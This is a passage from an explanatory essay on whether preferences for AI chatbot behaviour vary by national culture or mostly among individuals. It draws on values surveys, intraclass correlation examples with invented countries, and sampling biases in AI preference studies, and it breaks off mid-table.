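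In a follow-up, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), 70,000 visitors to the same website decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five in older puzzles about a runaway trolley. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker, 72 percent would divert it if the worker's body was needed to stop it, and 51 percent would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Support for the three actions followed the same order in all 42 countries.

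However, the level of support varied a lot. People were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easier to form new relationships. The researchers suggest that people elsewhere have more to lose from a view that makes them seem untrustworthy. The sample had the same bias toward young, educated men, and it included no African country, although Schwartz and Bardi found the clearest exception to the shared ranking in Africa.

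### Where the argument breaks down

Participants judged what a man should do in the trolley study and what a machine should do in the car study. Neither study included the same dilemma with both a person and a machine, so the two studies can't show whether approval carries over from people to machines, as the second premise requires.

Agreement about what makes a person good may not always carry over to AI. Almost everyone approves of an adult who is warm and devoted to a child, but most participants in the Global Dialogues wanted to discourage emotional attachment to AI. Other virtues have no obvious equivalent in a machine. A chatbot can't be brave in the ordinary sense if it has nothing to lose. If it should respect its superiors, someone has to decide whether its superiors are its users, the company that built it or the government of the country where it operates.

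The first premise can also be true without producing agreement, because people apply a shared value to different people. Suppose two neighboring countries both claim an island, and both publics value loyalty to their own group. When users ask a chatbot who owns the island, loyalty gives each public a reason to want the opposite answer. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) reports a related finding that people tended to condemn wrongs less when they happened far away or when local authorities approved of them.

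Societies may also rank the same values differently. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure rankings, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on their study, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father.

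### A niece, her uncle and a market stall

This matters for a chatbot when fairness conflicts with deference to elders. For example, a young woman and her uncle run a market stall and work equally hard. One month they make $900, and he keeps $600 and gives her $300. She asks a chatbot whether she should say something to him.

Fairness and respect are both on Curry and colleagues' list. Fairness includes dividing the proceeds of joint work equally or by contribution, and either method would give her $450, so by that value the chatbot should tell her to speak up. Respect includes obeying people higher in a hierarchy and deferring to older members of society, so by that value it should tell her to let the matter go. The chatbot could suggest a very polite way to raise the subject, but she would still be challenging her uncle's decision. It could also explain both sides and let her decide, but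 that makes her own judgment the final authority, and whether it should be is part of the conflict between the two values.

Suppose 95 percent of people in Aland and Boria, the two invented countries, approve of both fairness and respect for elders. Even so, 80 percent of Alanders might want the chatbot to encourage the niece, while 70 percent of Borians might want it to advise patience. Schwartz and Bardi found that most national samples ranked universalism, which includes equality, above conformity, while the black African samples ranked conformity first. These general rankings give some guidance, but they can't settle a particular family quarrel. Morality-as-cooperation can't settle it either, because under that theory the better choice is the one that does more for cooperation, and that depends on whether this family would suffer more from an argument or from a resentful niece.

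People who agree that the split should be fair can still disagree about which split is fair if the uncle did three times as much work. An equal split would still give the niece $450, but a split by contribution would give her $225, less than she got. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which players who had done more work thought the proportional split was fairer, while those who had done less preferred equal shares. To find out what publics want from the chatbot, researchers would have to show people in each country the niece's question and several possible replies, as Zhang and colleagues did with everyday prompts.

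## The view that preferences follow national cultures

Whether people want a chatbot to encourage them or to advise patience may depend on where they grew up. Average views on religion, family and authority differ a great deal between countries, and the differences last for decades. Researchers can predict these views fairly well for countries they have never surveyed. If these values also affect what people want from a chatbot, a company could estimate a public's preferences from its values, and a default that suits Swedes would often be wrong for Ethiopians.

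### How researchers map values

The best-known map of national values comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since the early 1980s. Each of the map's two axes is a cultural value dimension, a scale on which researchers place whole societies based on survey answers. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason and acceptance of social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and participation). *Inglehart's values*, a document on the website of Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, lists five measures for each axis.

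| Traditional versus secular-rational | Survival versus self-expression |
|---|---|
| How important God is in your life | How happy you are |
| Whether abortion can be justified | Whether homosexuality can be justified |
| How proud you are of your nationality | Whether you have signed a petition, or might |
| Whether more respect for authority would be a good thing | Whether most people can be trusted |
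| Whether children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | Whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |

Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, identified the axes with factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. For example, in countries where more people say God is very important to them, more people also tend to reject abortion and take great pride in their nationality. A country's average on one of these questions roughly predicts its averages on the others, so a single score can summarize all five.

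The score is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅. Each z is how far a country's average answer is above or below the average for all countries, in standard deviations, a common unit of spread. Measures that follow the rest of the group more closely get a larger weight, w. Suppose every weight is 0.2 and secular answers count as positive. A country that is one standard deviation to the traditional side on God and abortion, and half of one on the other three measures, scores −0.7. The next step is to find a second group of questions that varies independently of the first.

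Researchers use factor analysis to find the groups, but they choose which questions to include and what to call the results. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, report that the two axes account for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty measures of values. None of the ten measures in the table concerns machines or privacy, so a country's position may be a poor guide to what its people think about either subject.

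Geert Hofstede and Shalom Schwartz mapped cultures differently. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used questionnaires that IBM had given its employees in dozens of countries around 1970, so he could compare people with the same employer and similar jobs. His scheme now has six dimensions, including power distance (how much people accept that power is unequal) and individualism versus collectivism. Schwartz started from theory. He reasoned that every society has to settle certain problems, such as how independent individuals should be of their group, and he tested the resulting dimensions on teachers and students. This scheme compares societies and is separate from his ten types of individual values.

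The schemes overlap despite their different names. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) found that Hofstede's individualism, Schwartz's contrast between autonomy and embeddedness in a group, and both Inglehart-Welzel axes are highly correlated. Because the three schemes are based on different questions and different kinds of respondents, these correlations are good evidence that the measured differences are real.

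### How well the map predicts

Researchers found the same two axes when they repeated the 1990–91 analysis with data from 1995–98, although the later data included 23 more countries. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that later waves have also produced these axes. Countries have largely kept their relative positions, even as populations that became richer and better educated moved toward secular and self-expression values.

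Inglehart and Welzel also tested whether they could predict a country's position on the map without using its own answers. Their formula combined national income, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule, and a correction, calculated from earlier surveys, for the country's cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Islamic world. They applied it to 64 countries surveyed in 1999–2001. On average, the predicted and actual positions fit inside a circle covering less than 2 percent of the map. Twelve of the countries were new to the survey, and nine of those were mainly Muslim or in sub-Saharan Africa, groups with little earlier data. The researchers already had the results when they made these predictions, so this was a weaker test than a true forecast.

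The researchers then compared how much of the variation between national averages they could explain with economic facts, with cultural zones, and with both.

| Axis | Economy alone | Cultural zone alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational | 33% | 56% | 76% |
| Survival versus self-expression | 76% | 53% | 79% |

Cultural heritage adds 43 points to what the economy explains on the first axis but only 3 on the second, so the argument from inherited culture is strongest for religion, family and authority. Differences in trust and tolerance mostly follow wealth, and a company that built them into its AI's defaults might have to revise those defaults as countries developed.

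Religion alone doesn't explain why countries differ. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), a study of 65 societies, Inglehart and Wayne Baker found that members of different religions in the same country differ much less than countries do. By that finding, German Catholics should on average be closer to German Protestants than to Brazilian Catholics. Inglehart and Baker attribute this to a country's schools and mass media, which pass on a national culture to people of every faith.

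The map's questions also help predict answers to other questions. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions based on real people's answers to the map's questions, then had the models play those respondents and answer other questions from the World Values Survey. The simulated averages for ten countries were usually closer to the real ones than averages based on characteristics such as age and education. Adding nationality to these descriptions helped only modestly, which suggests that nationality affects the answers mainly through the values that go with it. However, the models may have learned some of these associations from published research on the survey.

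### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A map based on questions about God and abortion might be useless for smaller matters, which most requests to chatbots are about. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether values predict judgments of ordinary behavior. It surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors, including eating, arguing and flirting, in 10 situations, including a funeral, a library and a job interview. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate (−2.5) to extremely appropriate (2.5).

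To measure values, the researchers asked participants to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. A society scored high on "individualistic morality" if its people cared more about protecting individuals than about loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The scores measure much the same thing as the Inglehart-Welzel map. They correlated at 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at −0.83 with belief in God.

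The more individualistic societies were more permissive. Each additional point on the morality scale went with ratings 0.28 points higher, which implies a gap of about 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden. These societies were especially tolerant of behavior people consider vulgar, but stricter about behavior they consider inconsiderate. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for national income and for the tendency of neighboring societies and those with related languages to be alike.

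But norms varied far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere think that laughing suits a party better than a funeral, and societies ranked the 150 combinations from least to most appropriate in a similar order, with modest differences in how strict people were. The norms had also changed little since a survey in 2000–2003. Where they did change, they often changed in the same direction across societies. For example, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies that the researchers compared.

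The participants were not typical of their societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) use the same ratings and report that the average sample was 70 percent students, with an average age of 28. They also compare the participants' values with those in nationally representative surveys. The correlation across societies was 0.85 for belief in God, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.73 for freedom of choice on matters such as divorce. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples. So the order of societies in the study is probably roughly right, though the size of the gaps between them may be wrong.

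The data may be missing some of the largest differences between countries. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers left out the questions about kissing in the Saudi Arabian survey, and those about kissing and flirting in the Kuwaiti one.

### Testing the map on chatbot replies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the map also predicts which replies people want from a chatbot. In a pilot on Remesh, about 200 people in each of five countries judged replies to ten prompts, then wrote the replies they would want to four others. Of the four value dimensions the researchers considered, the two Inglehart-Welzel axes best distinguished one person's preferences from another's, so they used those axes for 42 of the main survey's 60 prompts. The other prompts concerned gender roles or Hofstede's individualism and collectivism.

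For the main survey, YouGov matched the 3,000 participants in each country (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to the national population by age, gender, education and region. The prompts included "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny toast for the wedding of a man the user once dated. A Meta model generated replies that expressed different values, and the researchers selected three for each prompt to show beside the model's ordinary reply. Professional translators produced the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions. About half of the Indian participants preferred to read the prompts in English.

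On the traditional-secular axis, someone who chose three secular replies (1 point each), two balanced (0.5 each) and two traditional (0) would average 4/7, or 0.57, slightly to the secular side. The researchers scored the other axis the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. They excluded choices of the model's ordinary reply from their main analysis because that reply usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave people an extra way to choose those values. How often people chose it differed by country.

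The distributions of scores for reply preferences looked very similar in the five countries, although the World Values Survey map places France well toward the secular end and Brazil and India toward the traditional end. If these preferences followed national values, the distributions should have differed more. In each country, scores peaked near the balanced point, and many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations, such as traditional and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two axes did not explain differences between countries on these prompts, although people within each country varied widely.

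Noise is unlikely to have hidden a large gap between countries. Individual scores are noisy because each depends on only a few choices, and this exaggerates the spread within a country. But the noise largely cancels out when scores are averaged over 3,000 people.

The survey tested only two dimensions, so the five publics may still want different things from AI in other respects. In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, the disagreement between Brazilians and Germans over using people's online activity was about privacy rather than tradition.

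### Why the countries looked alike

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary and apolitical to bring out national differences. The map is based on survey questions that directly address God, abortion and national pride, while someone who asks for travel tips may not need to take a position on any of them. The study of everyday norms complicates this explanation, because it found that values did predict judgments of mundane behavior. However, its participants were judging how other people should behave in public, which people don't do when they choose between two sets of travel tips.

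Another possibility is that five countries are too few. The survey included no country from Protestant Europe, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or the mainly Muslim world. Abels and colleagues, who wanted countries with very different values, chose nine from the outer edge of the map, including Sweden, Japan, Ghana and Jordan. None of the nine was in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Five countries are also too few for a reliable correlation, because the correlation between map position and average reply score would have to be about 0.88 or higher to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The small number of countries can't explain why France and Brazil looked alike, but it is a reason not to assume that Sweden and Jordan would.

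The explanation most damaging to the cultural view is that people's general values don't affect what they want from an AI. A devout woman might want comfort from her priest and plain information from a machine. The pilot is some evidence against this, since the replies people preferred did reflect the two axes. But in the main survey, participants may have chosen replies for reasons such as tone or usefulness. The values in some replies may also have been hard to notice. When the researchers used an AI model to judge which of two replies was more secular, its answers matched their labels only 80 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the language.

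These explanations predict different results for new surveys.

| Explanation | Everyday prompts in countries farther apart on the map | Prompts on God, abortion or national pride in the same five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts avoid contested subjects | Countries still look alike | France separates from Brazil and India |
| The five countries are too few and too similar | Countries separate | Little change |
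| General values don't carry over to AI replies | Countries still look alike | Countries still look alike, even if their opinions differ |

Suppose a father asks a chatbot what to tell his daughter when she asks if God exists. One reply says that God exists, another says there is no good evidence for it, and a third explains what believers and nonbelievers think. If everyday prompts had hidden national differences, more Brazilians than French people should choose the first reply. If people's general values don't carry over to what they want from AI, the third might be the most popular by a similar margin in both countries, because even firm believers and atheists may not want a machine to settle the question for their children.

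In a similar prompt, a woman might ask for help deciding whether to end a pregnancy. The replies could urge her to continue it, stress that the choice is hers, or describe her options without advice. The first explanation predicts that the French would be more likely than Indians or Brazilians to favor the reply stressing that the choice is hers. The third predicts that publics with very different views of abortion would choose similar replies.

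National pride is harder to test, because researchers can't show everyone the same reply. A chatbot that tells an Indian to be proud of India would have to tell an Italian to be proud of Italy. If fewer Italians chose the patriotic reply, Italians might care less about patriotism in general, or they might be unhappy with Italy at the moment.

More than one explanation could be true. The everyday norms study found real but modest differences across 90 societies, and differences of that size could be hard to detect in only five countries. A more direct test would be to ask people the map's ten questions and have the same people choose between AI replies on religion, abortion and patriotism. If devout people in every country preferred the religious replies, general values would carry over to AI, and countries with more devout people should differ from the rest on those subjects. If devout and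 secular people chose the same replies, a company would have little reason to set defaults by a country's position on the map.

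## The view that most disagreement lies inside countries

A devout Brazilian and an atheist Brazilian may differ more in what they want from a chatbot than the average Brazilian and the average French person do. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in the Community Alignment survey, where preferences were distributed similarly in all five countries but varied widely among the people in each. If that pattern is general, a national average describes few individuals, and it is hard to predict what users want from where they live. Researchers can test this by measuring how much of the total disagreement is between countries and how much is within them.

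### Splitting the disagreement in two

The usual measure of disagreement is variance, the average squared distance between people's answers and the overall average. It has two parts that add up exactly to the total. Between-country variance comes from the distance between each national average and the overall average. Within-country variance comes from the distance between each person's answer and the average for their own country. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that is between countries:

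intraclass correlation = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

It is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone in the same country gives the same answer.

For example, four people in each of two invented countries, Aland and Boria, rate from 0 to 10 how careful a chatbot should be about religious feelings.

| Country | Answers | National average | Variance within the country |
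|---|---|---|---|
| Aland | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Boria | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 5 |

The Alanders' answers are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their average. The squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the variance among Alanders is 5. The variance among Borians is also 5. The overall average is 6, and each national average is one point from it, so the between-country variance is 1. The intraclass correlation is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 0.17. Borians are two points more cautious on average, but 83 percent of the disagreement is among people in the same country.

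Countries can therefore differ widely even when the intraclass correlation is low. In the Community Alignment survey, participants chose the Meta model's ordinary reply 61 percent of the time in the United States and 35 percent of the time in India, with the other three countries in between. If choosing that reply counts as 1 and any other choice as 0, country accounts for only about 3 percent of the variance in choices. The share is small because each choice, being either 0 or 1, is further from its national average than the American and Indian averages are from each other.

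### How much of the difference in values is national

The best-known evidence that values vary mostly within countries comes from Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?* They used three sets of data, each with a different way of measuring values:

- Schwartz's own survey of values, completed by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- a questionnaire that describes imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one, completed by representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
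- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totaling 84,887 people in 62 countries

They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values related to autonomy, competence and relationships. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes their culture from others. This fits Schwartz and Bardi's earlier finding that Black African teachers and students ranked conformity highest, while most other samples did not.

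One objection is that people judge themselves against their neighbors. A fairly obedient woman in a very obedient society might describe herself as independent, which would hide a real difference between her society and others. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether this effect or differences in answering habits explained their results, and ruled out both.

Economic preferences show a similar pattern. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and the tendency to return favors and retaliate for harm among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Countries differed substantially on these preferences, but people within the same country differed even more.

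The share of variance between countries depends heavily on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated intraclass correlations for 243 World Values Survey questions and had independent judges sort them by subject. The table shows the typical share for six of the subjects.

| Subject | Share between countries |
|---|---|
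| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

No question had more variance between countries than within them. Even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the disagreement was among people in the same country. But country accounted for about three times as much of the disagreement on sexuality and religion as on science and technology. If preferences about chatbots follow the same pattern, nationality would be a poor predictor of how people want a chatbot to explain a scientific discovery, but a better predictor of how they want it to discuss sex or faith.

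These shares may also change over time. In a comment on Fischer and Schwartz's study, Greenfield (2013) suggests that they would have found a larger national share some decades earlier. Her theory connects values to local conditions, such as whether a community is rural, poor and isolated. As some parts of a country urbanize and others don't, its people's values could become more varied. She presents this change as a likely result of her theory, and confirming it would require comparable surveys from earlier decades.

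### What averaging does

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) give the main reply to Fischer and Schwartz in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals can't show that national culture is weak. When they averaged people's answers to the World Values Survey within towns and regions, nations accounted for most of the variation among these local averages. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and categories such as age and education, explained almost nothing more. The paper compares national culture to a gravitational field that holds individuals and subcultures around a common center.

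Aland and Boria can show how both sides could be right. Averaging many answers from one person has a different effect from averaging answers from many people.

Combining many answers from one person removes accidents, such as a misread question or a passing mood. Suppose that of the within-country variance of 5, lasting disagreement between people accounts for 1 and accidents account for 4. If each person answers k questions that show the same national gap, and the accidents are independent, averaging the answers divides the accidental part by k:

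intraclass correlation = 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 4/k)

The result is 0.17 for one question, as before, but rises to 0.42 for ten and approaches 0.5 for a very large number. Averages of many answers separate the countries better than single answers do, but averaging does not remove people's lasting disagreements.

Combining answers from many people removes those disagreements too. If researchers average one answer from each of 100 randomly chosen people in each of many towns, the within-country variance among the town averages falls from 5 to 0.05, assuming the towns in a country don't otherwise differ. Country then accounts for 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95 percent, of the variance. Researchers who know that a town is in Boria can predict its average answer very well, but they still can't predict one resident's answer with much accuracy.

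Akaliyski and colleagues describe averaging as a way to eliminate random noise and arbitrary variation. Averaging reduces the effect of misread questions, but it also hides real convictions, such as those of an atheist in a devout town. Whether those convictions should count as noise depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024), written by four of the same researchers and three others, makes a related distinction between research on how culture shapes individual minds and research, pioneered by Hofstede, that compares whole societies. Predicting what one user will ask of a chatbot requires figures for individuals, even if the figures for towns are also correct.

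### Country and social background

Education, income, age or religion might explain disagreement better than nationality does if most of it lies within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared these explanations using the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the survey's questions on values and opinions, including trust, climate change, gay rights and obedience in children. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers used its most common answer.

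The researchers then scored how closely each person agreed with each model. On a five-point question, someone who answered 5 when the model answered 3 would score 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The overall score was the average across the 45 questions that all ten models had answered. They then tested how well country, 15 social characteristics, or both predicted a person's score.

| Information used | Share of variance explained, depending on the model |
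|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8% |
| 15 social characteristics alone | About the same as country, or less |
| Both | 27.8% to 42.8% |

For every model, age, sex, education, income, religion and nationality together explained less than half of the variance in how far people agreed with the chatbot. Two people who matched on all of these could still differ considerably, which supports the view that disagreement is mostly individual.

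However, country alone predicted agreement at least about as well as 15 facts about a person combined. Differences in social makeup explained little of the gap between countries. They could matter if, for example, graduates agree more with AI models, because a country with more graduates would then have a higher average. But when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the national samples to have roughly the same social makeup, the differences between countries hardly shrank. The reweighting didn't fully equalize religion, so religious differences may still explain some of the gap.

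Country mattered less on the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, which ask about general aims such as safety or independence. For six of the ten models, it explained much less of the variance than social characteristics did. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, for which country explained much more than social characteristics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set of questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding of wide agreement on basic values, since people who share those values can still follow different national debates about the European Union or adoption by gay couples.

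The study measures agreement with models' stated values rather than what people want AI to do. A Bulgarian who disagrees with a model about gay rights may be satisfied with how it helps with a tax form, and a Swede who agrees with it may not want it to express opinions at all. People with opposite views can also get the same score. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6. The percentages in the table could therefore be higher or lower than the shares of disagreement about values themselves.

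*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people want by asking them to judge AI replies. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each gave 25 ratings, for a total of 27,375, on qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Men rated replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated replies 27.9 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

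These percentages are gaps between group averages, so they can't be compared directly with shares of variance. A group could give much higher ratings on average while its members still disagreed widely. The figures also don't show whether being German or American matters more than being a man or a woman. But when Ali and colleagues trained models on the preferences of different groups, the models behaved differently, so the gaps were large enough to affect what users would see. Training that preserved disagreement also reduced toxicity by roughly 53 percent more than training on the majority's rating did.

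### How much individual variation is real

The Community Alignment survey is the most direct evidence that people in the same country want different replies from a chatbot, but it provides little information about each person. Each participant saw 20 prompts, only about seven of which concerned each Inglehart-Welzel axis, and the main analysis left out prompts where the participant chose the model's ordinary reply. That would leave fewer than three choices per axis to analyze for a typical participant in the United States.

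With so few choices, people could appear to have different values even if they chose at random. Each choice scores 0, 0.5 or 1. If all three scores are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.167. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.41. The standard deviation of an average of n independent choices is 0.41 divided by the square root of n, which is about 0.15 for seven choices and 0.22 for three or four, on a scale of only 0 to 1.

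The next table shows the result of this formula for each country, assuming that people chose the ordinary reply as often on these prompts as on the others.

| Country | Ordinary reply chosen | Choices left per axis | Standard deviation from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
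| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

People choosing at random would also produce a pattern like the one Zhang and colleagues report, with most scores near the balanced point and many people in each of the four combinations of values. Someone who makes three random choices on an axis has a 26 percent chance of averaging exactly 0.5. Otherwise the average is at most one-third or at least two-thirds, which looks like a clear leaning. With three choices on each axis, about 55 percent of random choosers would appear to lean clearly on both, with about 14 percent in each of the four combinations, such as traditional and self-expressive.

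People probably didn't choose entirely at random, since the replies participants preferred in the pilot study reflected the two axes. Someone who always wanted the balanced reply would add no noise. The calculation shows that noise could account for a large share of the spread. For example, if scores in a country had a standard deviation of 0.30 and noise alone had one of 0.22, the variances would be 0.09 and about 0.05, so a little under half of the apparent variation would reflect lasting differences between people. The noise would also lower the intraclass correlation, because it adds mainly to the variance within countries.

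Other evidence also suggests that people often choose replies for reasons unrelated to values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring a reply in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent mentioned factual accuracy. Participants didn't always mention values more often when the replies differed more in the values they expressed. In the Community Alignment survey, a participant who chose a secular reply because it was clearer would still have moved toward the secular end of the scale.

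A person's priorities may also change from one subject to another. Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to complete questionnaires on their general values and then rank the values that mattered in particular situations. A person's questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights, but much less on personal life choices. A single score for each person would therefore be a poor guide to what they want.

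Repeat measurement could separate lasting preferences from noise. Researchers could show the same people new prompts a few weeks later, or split each person's choices in half and check whether those who favored secular replies in one half also did so in the other. The separate Community Alignment dataset is better suited to this than the survey because half of its participants made at least 67 comparisons, but researchers would first have to score its replies for the values they express. If people's two scores were closely related, the wide variation within countries would be genuine. If they were almost unrelated, the survey would support only the weaker conclusion that the five publics have similar averages on these prompts.

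### People's own values and those of their culture

People can also disagree with what they believe their culture expects. A young man in Seoul might think Koreans expect a son to take a secure job to please his parents, while he thinks a son should choose his own career. He would give the first view if a survey asked what is proper in Korea and the second if it asked what he wants.

Yao and colleagues asked participants both what they personally considered important or appropriate and what they believed their culture broadly expects today, even if they disagreed with it. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Because the same people gave both, differences in who took part can't explain the gap. Yao and colleagues point out that people's perceptions of their community may exaggerate its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people value.

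In the personal answers, social groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures themselves. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average distance was 0.306 between demographic groups and 0.354 between cultures. The study had only somewhat more than 150 people per culture, so chance could make small groups look more different than they are. But a random subset of a culture's participants generally matched the full sample better than a demographic group did, which suggests the group differences are partly real. All four societies in the study were Asian, and three share a Confucian heritage, so the distance between cultures would probably be larger in a worldwide sample.

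When AI models simulate people from a given culture, their answers tend to be closer to what people think their culture values than to what those people value themselves. Yao and colleagues found this in nearly all the cultures they tested. The simulated answers also varied less than those of real people, so a company that used them to estimate what Koreans want could overestimate how much Koreans agree.

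The same confusion can affect surveys of real people. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum preferred AI agents tailored to their culture, but an agent like this could follow either the values most people hold or the norms they think others expect. The young man in Seoul might support such an agent and still be annoyed when it advises him to take the secure job.

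## The view that samples create the differences, or hide them

Most people who have told researchers what they want from AI had already signed up with a company to take paid online surveys. Such people may be fairly typical of the public in Germany, but in Nigeria they are more likely than other Nigerians to live in a city and be well educated. Some of the agreement and some of the disagreement between countries may therefore come from who took part.

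### Who took part

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers who were fluent in English and lived in the country where they were born. About 100,000 workers qualified, and 69 percent of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 who qualified in Africa lived in South Africa. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who went online only by phone.

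The researchers set quotas to balance the world's regions, but most regions are still represented mainly by one or two countries. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Mexico and Chile account for 132 of the 146 born in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Israel for 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. None of the 19 born in Nigeria or the nine born in India lived in their country of birth. The dataset includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus, too few to show what either group wants from AI.

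OpenAI let participants explain their rankings in their own language but required them to read English. The company acknowledges that this and other requirements biased the selection of participants.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), a study from the team behind the Global Dialogues, casts doubt on the Collective Intelligence Project's description of the dialogues' participants as "a representative sample of the globe". The study compared seven rounds, with about 7,500 participants in all, to the world's population. Its index equals 1 minus the share of the sample that would have to change groups to match the population, so a perfect match scores 1. The dialogues scored 0.99 on gender. When the groups combined country, gender and age, the average score was 0.34, meaning about two-thirds of participants would have to change groups. Even a perfectly chosen sample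 of 1,000 would score 0.79, because there are more groups than people in the sample. Rural people were severely underrepresented.

YouGov's samples are larger, but its panels also consist of people who chose to join. For Meta's 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in four countries. About a third were interested in a weekend of discussion, and 1,545 (9 percent) took part. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. But about 60 percent of participants in every country had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Non-users were generally more cautious, and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive, so the forum probably made all four publics look more permissive than they were. Comparison with the control group can't reveal this bias, because its members had also volunteered for the weekend.

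YouGov also ran an earlier edition of the free-speech survey. It matched the samples to each population by age, gender and region, but by education and ethnicity only in some countries. In some parts of the world, it couldn't ask about controversial topics. If people in those places have unusually strict views, leaving them out makes countries look more alike than they are.

The World Values Survey instead aims for a probability sample, in which chance decides who is invited, and its interviewers mostly visit people at home, according to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which uses its data. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that the interviewers work in each country's official languages. Participants therefore need neither English nor an internet connection.

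### How much a small sample can show

Even a perfectly random sample can be unlucky. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

When 10 out of 20 people say yes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 20), or about 22 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. With 3,000 people, the margin is about 2 points. Comparing two countries adds uncertainty because either sample could be off. With 20 people in each country, the margin on the difference is about 31 points.

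| Exercise | People per country | Margin on a 50% answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
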